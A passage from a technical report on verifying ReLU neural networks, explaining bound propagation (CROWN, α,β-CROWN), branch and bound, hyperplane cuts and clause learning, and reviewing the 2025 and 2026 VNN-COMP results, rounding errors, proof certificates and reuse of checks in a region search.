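f(x) ≥ x − 4 − 3(x − 5)/4 − (x − 5)/4 = 1

This proves that the whole region is safe for T = 1 without any cases.

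The relaxation isn't always this accurate. On [0, 4] the output never falls below 0, so the region is safe for T = 0. But the sum for the neuron that switches on at 2 ranges from −2 to 2, and its triangle allows an output of 1 at x = 2, where the true output is 0. The neuron's weight is −6, so the lower bound on f at x = 2 is −3 instead of 3. This is the lowest value the triangles allow on [0, 4]. Interval arithmetic would give a lower bound of −12.

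The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where its height is −ab/(b − a). Doubling both a and b doubles this height, so a wider region makes the approximation worse for every neuron that is already unfixed. A wider region also usually leaves more neurons unfixed.

### Carrying the bounds back to the inputs

The triangles turn the check into a linear program, but solving one for a large network is slow. CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids this by using only one line above each neuron and one below it. To find a lower bound on the output, it works backward:

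1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each unfixed neuron with a line, using the line above if the neuron's weight is negative and the line below if it is positive.
3. Each line is a formula in z, and z is a weighted sum of the previous layer. CROWN substitutes that sum and repeats step 2 until only the inputs remain.
4. It sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula smaller.

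The method also needs a and b for every neuron. It gets them by applying the same steps to each neuron's sum, one layer at a time.

There is a choice of lines below the neuron, because h ≥ αz holds for any slope α from 0 to 1. The choice can matter a great deal. On [2.5, 4.5], the example network is

f(x) = 9 − 3x + 3R(x − 3) + R(x − 4)

and both remaining neurons are unfixed. If both lines have slope 0, the bound is 9 − 3x, which falls to −4.5. If the first has slope 1 instead, the terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent until the bound stops improving. These calculations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can carry out many of them at once.

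### Branch and bound

If the lower bound is below T, the verifier splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part. It discards the parts whose bounds reach T and splits the others again. This is called branch and bound. The verifier also tests points in the remaining parts to look for a real counterexample.

On [0, 4] with T = 0, the verifier needs only one split, on the neuron that switches on at 2. When this neuron is off, f is a sum of two ReLUs with positive weights, so it can't be negative. When it is on, f(x) = 9 − 3x + 3R(x − 3). Since R(x − 3) is at least x − 3, f(x) ≥ 9 − 3x + 3(x − 3) = 0. The proof therefore checks two cases instead of all eight on/off combinations of the three unfixed neurons.

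The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, combines these methods. The β refers to a way of using the split to improve the bound. Suppose the lower bound on some branch is x, where x runs from 0 to 4, and the branch requires x − 2 ≥ 0. Ignoring that requirement gives a minimum of 0. Because x − 2 can't be negative on this branch, the bound stays valid if the verifier subtracts any positive multiple β of it. With β = 1, this leaves x − (x − 2) = 2, the correct minimum. The verifier can adjust β by gradient ascent too, so it doesn't need to solve a linear program for each branch.

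One tool in the field's annual contest shows how much splitting contributes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples with a gradient attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 safe queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, while α,β-CROWN proved all of them. Across the main track, SuperSimple produced 544 proofs and α,β-CROWN produced 1,982.

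### Splitting along a slanted line

Halving the range of one input can fail even on a tiny network. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example

max(x, y) = x + R(y − x)

where x and y run from 0 to 1. The output is never above 1. This is a threshold question with the inequality reversed. The sum y − x runs from −1 to 1, so the triangle limits the ReLU to (y − x + 1)/2 and the output to (x + y + 1)/2, which can be as high as 1.5.

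Cutting the square into smaller squares never brings the bound down to 1, because a square of width w in the corner where x and y are both close to 1 still has a bound of 1 + w/2. The neuron switches along the diagonal y = x, and no cut parallel to the sides of the square follows that line. Cutting along the diagonal fixes the neuron as on or off in each half. The output is then y in one half and x in the other, so it is at most 1 in both.

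Their tool, DCut, makes such cuts by introducing new input coordinates, one of which measures the distance from the cut. It then calculates bounds in the new coordinates and again in the old ones, and keeps the tighter bounds. In the example, the new coordinates alone still give 1.5, because the rotated box around the triangular half contains points outside the original square. The second calculation, which still treats the neuron as fixed, gives 1. In deeper networks, DCut can only approximate a neuron's sum, so it may need a third part, where the neuron could still be on or off.

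ReluVal splits the input region by halving one input's range at a time. On ACAS Xu, DCut analysed fewer parts than ReluVal in about 94% of cases, and in one case it proved the property with 64 parts instead of 33,000. But it was faster in only about 12% of cases, because each cut requires solving linear programs. DCut is also not guaranteed to finish.

Hjort and Rezine suspect that the method works best when a property depends on a strong relation between several inputs. This could make it useful for region search. In the earlier example with a free temperature t, the output was f(p + t), so the network's neurons switch along slanted lines such as p + t = 6. Such a line would still cross some of the boxes produced by halving the range of the setting or the temperature.

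### Learning from branches that fail

Ordinary branch and bound can repeat work. If two neuron states together rule out a counterexample, the search may still try the same pair again in other branches. Solvers for propositional logic avoid this by learning a clause that forbids the combination. Forbidding one combination of two neuron states removes a quarter of all on/off patterns.

The verifier NeuralSAT applies this idea to neural networks. It has a search engine that chooses neuron states, like an ordinary SMT solver, but it tests the choices with linear relaxations instead of an exact arithmetic solver alone. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, extended it into a tool called VeriStable. They illustrate the search with a network that has two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs. The property is that the first output is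 always larger:

1. The initial bounds allow the difference between the outputs to be as low as −0.166. Linear programming raises this to −0.094 and shows that one of the neurons is always on.
2. VeriStable considers another neuron in both states at the same time. If it is off, the difference is at least 0.0001, so this branch contains no counterexample. VeriStable learns the clause that the neuron must be on.
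3. If the neuron is on, the difference could still be −0.094, so VeriStable splits this branch on a third neuron.

VeriStable repeats the search for fixed neurons in step 1 after every split, since a neuron can be unfixed on the whole region but fixed on one branch. It also restarts from time to time, keeping its learned clauses but choosing neurons in a different order, which limits the damage from a bad early choice. In tests that included a new set of difficult problems, VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT did without these additions.

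### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP gives each tool the same queries on rented computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN came first in the main track with 2,575 solved queries. NeuralSAT solved 2,437, and PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, solved 2,092.

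The 2026 main track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 queries, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, followed by PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The benchmarks change from year to year, so the totals don't measure progress between the two competitions.

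The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks. Time limits are per query and in some cases are averages.

| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Limit (s) | Proofs | Counter-examples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 116 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 600 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 30 | 4,000 | 20 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
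| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet images (VGGNet-16) | 150,000 | 138 million | 1,200 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Images, vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 480 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The lattice benchmark closely resembles the region check in this report. Each network has one output, and a tool must decide whether that output stays on one side of a threshold over a whole square of inputs. Four other tools also answered all 32 queries correctly, although one of them, SobolBox, relies on sampling and doesn't prove its "safe" answers.

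Checking the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster since 2017. Reluplex needed nearly three hours for each proof of the property about distant, slower aircraft. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries, which include this property on every network, in less than two minutes each. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries, which appear to be this property. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

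No general SMT solver took part in either year. SobolBox uses Z3 only to read the input limits and to compare its estimated output range with the property. Z3 failed even on easy ACAS Xu queries in 2017, but it handled Intel's 21-neuron networks, so a general solver can still be good enough for small models.

Marabou isn't in the results for either year, although its developers contributed a benchmark on changes in image data. The competition therefore gives no direct comparison with Marabou 2.0, which they described in 2024.

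These percentages may understate or overstate how well the tools would do on a new network. The CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks exclude queries that a CROWN-style method could prove by itself, so the remaining queries are harder than average. But most teams tune their tools for particular benchmarks, and a designer with a new network may get worse results without that tuning. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs none.

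### What makes a check hard

α,β-CROWN left 209 queries in the 2026 main track without a correct answer, and 205 of them came from seven image benchmarks. But VGGNet-16 also reads images and is by far the largest network in the table. Its queries allow changes to anything from one pixel to all of them, and α,β-CROWN proved every one. The number of weights or inputs alone doesn't explain the failures.

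The number of unfixed neurons is a better guide. ReLUSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more unfixed neurons. To see how this is possible, take a neuron whose sum z is always positive in the region. There, R(z) equals

c + R(z − c) − R(c − z)

for any constant c. If c lies within the range of z, one fixed neuron has become two unfixed ones. The function and the region are unchanged, so any extra difficulty comes from the verifier's own method. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries in this benchmark. PyRAT, which had solved every ACAS Xu query, solved 78%, and SuperSimple solved 43%.

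Over a wide region, more neurons can be either active or inactive, but the verifier can compensate by splitting the input ranges if the network has only a few inputs. One benchmark involves checking certificates for control systems over their entire range of states, using networks with two to six inputs, and three tools solved all 12 queries. With thousands of inputs, the verifier has to split on neurons instead.

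How a network is trained can affect the number of timeouts more than the radius does. Konstantin Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images on several networks trained to be robust. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, it ran out of time on 6.6% of the images for one network and 14.3% for a wider version. With changes of up to 8/255, both figures were about 1.3%. The networks tested at 8/255 were trained for that larger radius, which probably left fewer neurons that could be either on or off within a region. Their lower accuracy may also have helped, because a wrongly classified image is already a counterexample.

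Functions other than ReLU cause a different problem. A vision transformer multiplies computed values together and uses exponentials, so a verifier must approximate curved surfaces as well as bent lines. The vision transformer benchmark used two very small networks, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of its 200 queries unsolved. The traffic sign networks use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1. No straight line can follow a jump closely, and no tool proved any of these queries safe. The sign function also has no useful slope for gradient attacks to follow, which may be why Vibecheck found only 22 counterexamples and PyRAT only one, compared with 36 for α,β-CROWN.

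A smooth function isn't necessarily a serious obstacle. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 queries about electrical power networks that included sigmoids, sines and cosines.

Some of Intel's settings take only whole numbers, which verifiers for continuous inputs don't handle directly. To check a region, the designer can let such a setting take any real value in its range. A proof then covers the whole numbers too, but a counterexample might lie between them. If it does, the designer can fix the setting at each whole number in turn. A clock setting with a radius of 5 ticks has 11 possible values, so this takes at most 11 checks. For a setting with named options, or several whole-number settings at once, the number of checks multiplies.

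Another method adds ReLUs that detect fractional values. The SAT ReLU benchmark uses it to turn logical formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, and the proof that verification is NP-complete uses a similar construction. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and two other tools solved all 100 queries, with an average time limit of 100 seconds per query. The formulas were random, so this result doesn't contradict the exponential worst-case running time.

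### Rounding errors and false answers

Most dedicated verifiers calculate with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and rounding can make them report an unsafe region as safe. In the six-neuron example, suppose T = 1.00000001. The region [5, 9] is unsafe because f(5) = 1, which is below T. But a verifier using 32-bit numbers would round T to 1 and report the region as proven safe.

Errors also occur in the other direction. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one with an exact check of each counterexample and one with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, 433 "safe" answers changed from correct to incorrect. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, whose "safe" answers were never proofs. The other 51, from four other tools, don't prove that those tools were wrong, because relaxing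 a property can create counterexamples that the original property doesn't have.

For 2026, the organisers changed the rule so that a counterexample counts against another tool only if it satisfies the input limits exactly and violates the property when a fixed version of the standard software runs the network. If its output is off by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but other tools are not penalised. The standard software also rounds, so the rule makes the results repeatable but does not establish what the network does in exact arithmetic.

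Even under this rule, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. NeuralSAT had 94 such answers and α,β-CROWN had one. These figures combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's 955 penalties, for example, came at least partly from a bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples.

A false proof can also go unnoticed, because the organisers usually learn of it only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. There is reason to doubt this result, since ACT solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 queries and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The vision transformer benchmark's creators had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.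 Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors but, according to Katz and colleagues, is usually at least ten times slower. PyRAT's developers say its results remain correct despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. One way to achieve this is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this loosens the bounds slightly, so a tool may fail to prove a property that only just holds.

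A third approach is for the verifier to produce a certificate that a separate program can check. Take the region [5, 7] and a search for outputs of at most 0.9. In the case where x is at most 6, the constraints include y = x − 4, x ≥ 5 and y ≤ 0.9. Combining them gives

0.9 ≥ y = x − 4 ≥ 1

which is impossible. The certificate only has to list which constraints to add and what to multiply them by. A short program can confirm the result with exact fractions, without having to find the combination itself. The full proof needs one such certificate for every branch, and the program must also check that the branches cover every case. Reluplex made roughly 37,000 splits per network for one ACAS Xu property, so a proof of that kind would contain about as many certificates. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

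A region search could limit how much exact computation it does. When a check fails, running the network once with exact fractions confirms the counterexample. Before returning a region, the program needs an exact proof or certificate for that region only. This final check catches the mistake if the fast verifier wrongly accepted the region. To report that no region exists, the program needs an exact proof that no candidate is left.

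### Thousands of similar checks

The competition treats every query as a separate problem, but a region search runs thousands of similar queries on one network. A tool that wins the competition may be a poor choice if the search has to restart it for every query. Ladner and colleagues measured start-up times from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, with 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN.

On case 1:3 of Intel's s2 receiver, GearSATδ needed about 3,550 region checks. Just starting α,β-CROWN for each check would take five and a half hours in total, while Z3 finished the whole search in 22 minutes. To match Z3, the verifier would have to stay loaded between checks. The organisers are considering a batch mode for future competitions, which could show which tools handle repeated checks well.

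About 97% of the checks in that case ended in a counterexample, which favours running a quick attack before attempting a proof, as in GearOPT-BO. In the 2026 main track, SuperSimple's simple gradient attack found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. A search that starts with such an attack would need the verifier mainly for regions that are safe or nearly safe.

A search could also reuse what the verifier has learned, but some of it becomes false when the region changes. On [5, 7], an output of at most 0.9 would require the neuron that switches on at 6 to be on, and a verifier can learn this as a clause. The clause is false on [4, 6], because x = 4.5 gives an output of 0.5 with this neuron off. A search that kept the clause would miss that counterexample and could accept an unsafe region.

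There are three situations where reuse is safe:

- The new region lies inside the old one. This happens when a binary search on the radius moves to a smaller region with the same centre.
- The threshold falls and the region stays the same or shrinks. A branch with no output below 1 has none below 0.9 either.
- The clause follows from the network alone. In the example, the neuron that switches on at 8 can never be on while the one at 6 is off, whatever the region.

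GearSAT usually moves to a new centre, so the first two situations help less than they would in a search around one point. But a program could calculate bounds and clauses once for the whole range of permitted settings, extended by the stability radius, and use them in every check, though they would be weaker than those calculated for one small region. Within a single check, DCut already reuses the bounds for a larger part of the region in the smaller parts inside it.

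A faster region check speeds up only one of GearSATδ's two solver calls, since the other is used to find each candidate. If both calls take equally long, even an instant region check would only halve the total time.

Dedicated verifiers are less suited to finding candidates because every lemma contains an "or". The competition's format accepts a list of alternatives, each a set of constraints joined by "and". With five knobs, each lemma has up to 10 alternatives, so three lemmas produce up to 1,000 combinations. Many of these contradict each other, but a program would have to remove them before passing the query to the verifier. A general SMT solver can take the lemmas as they are.

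The published experiments with GearSATδ and GearOPT-BO used Z3 for both kinds of query, so they don't show how much time a dedicated verifier would save. In 2024, Brauße and colleagues were still adding support for such verifiers to SMLP.
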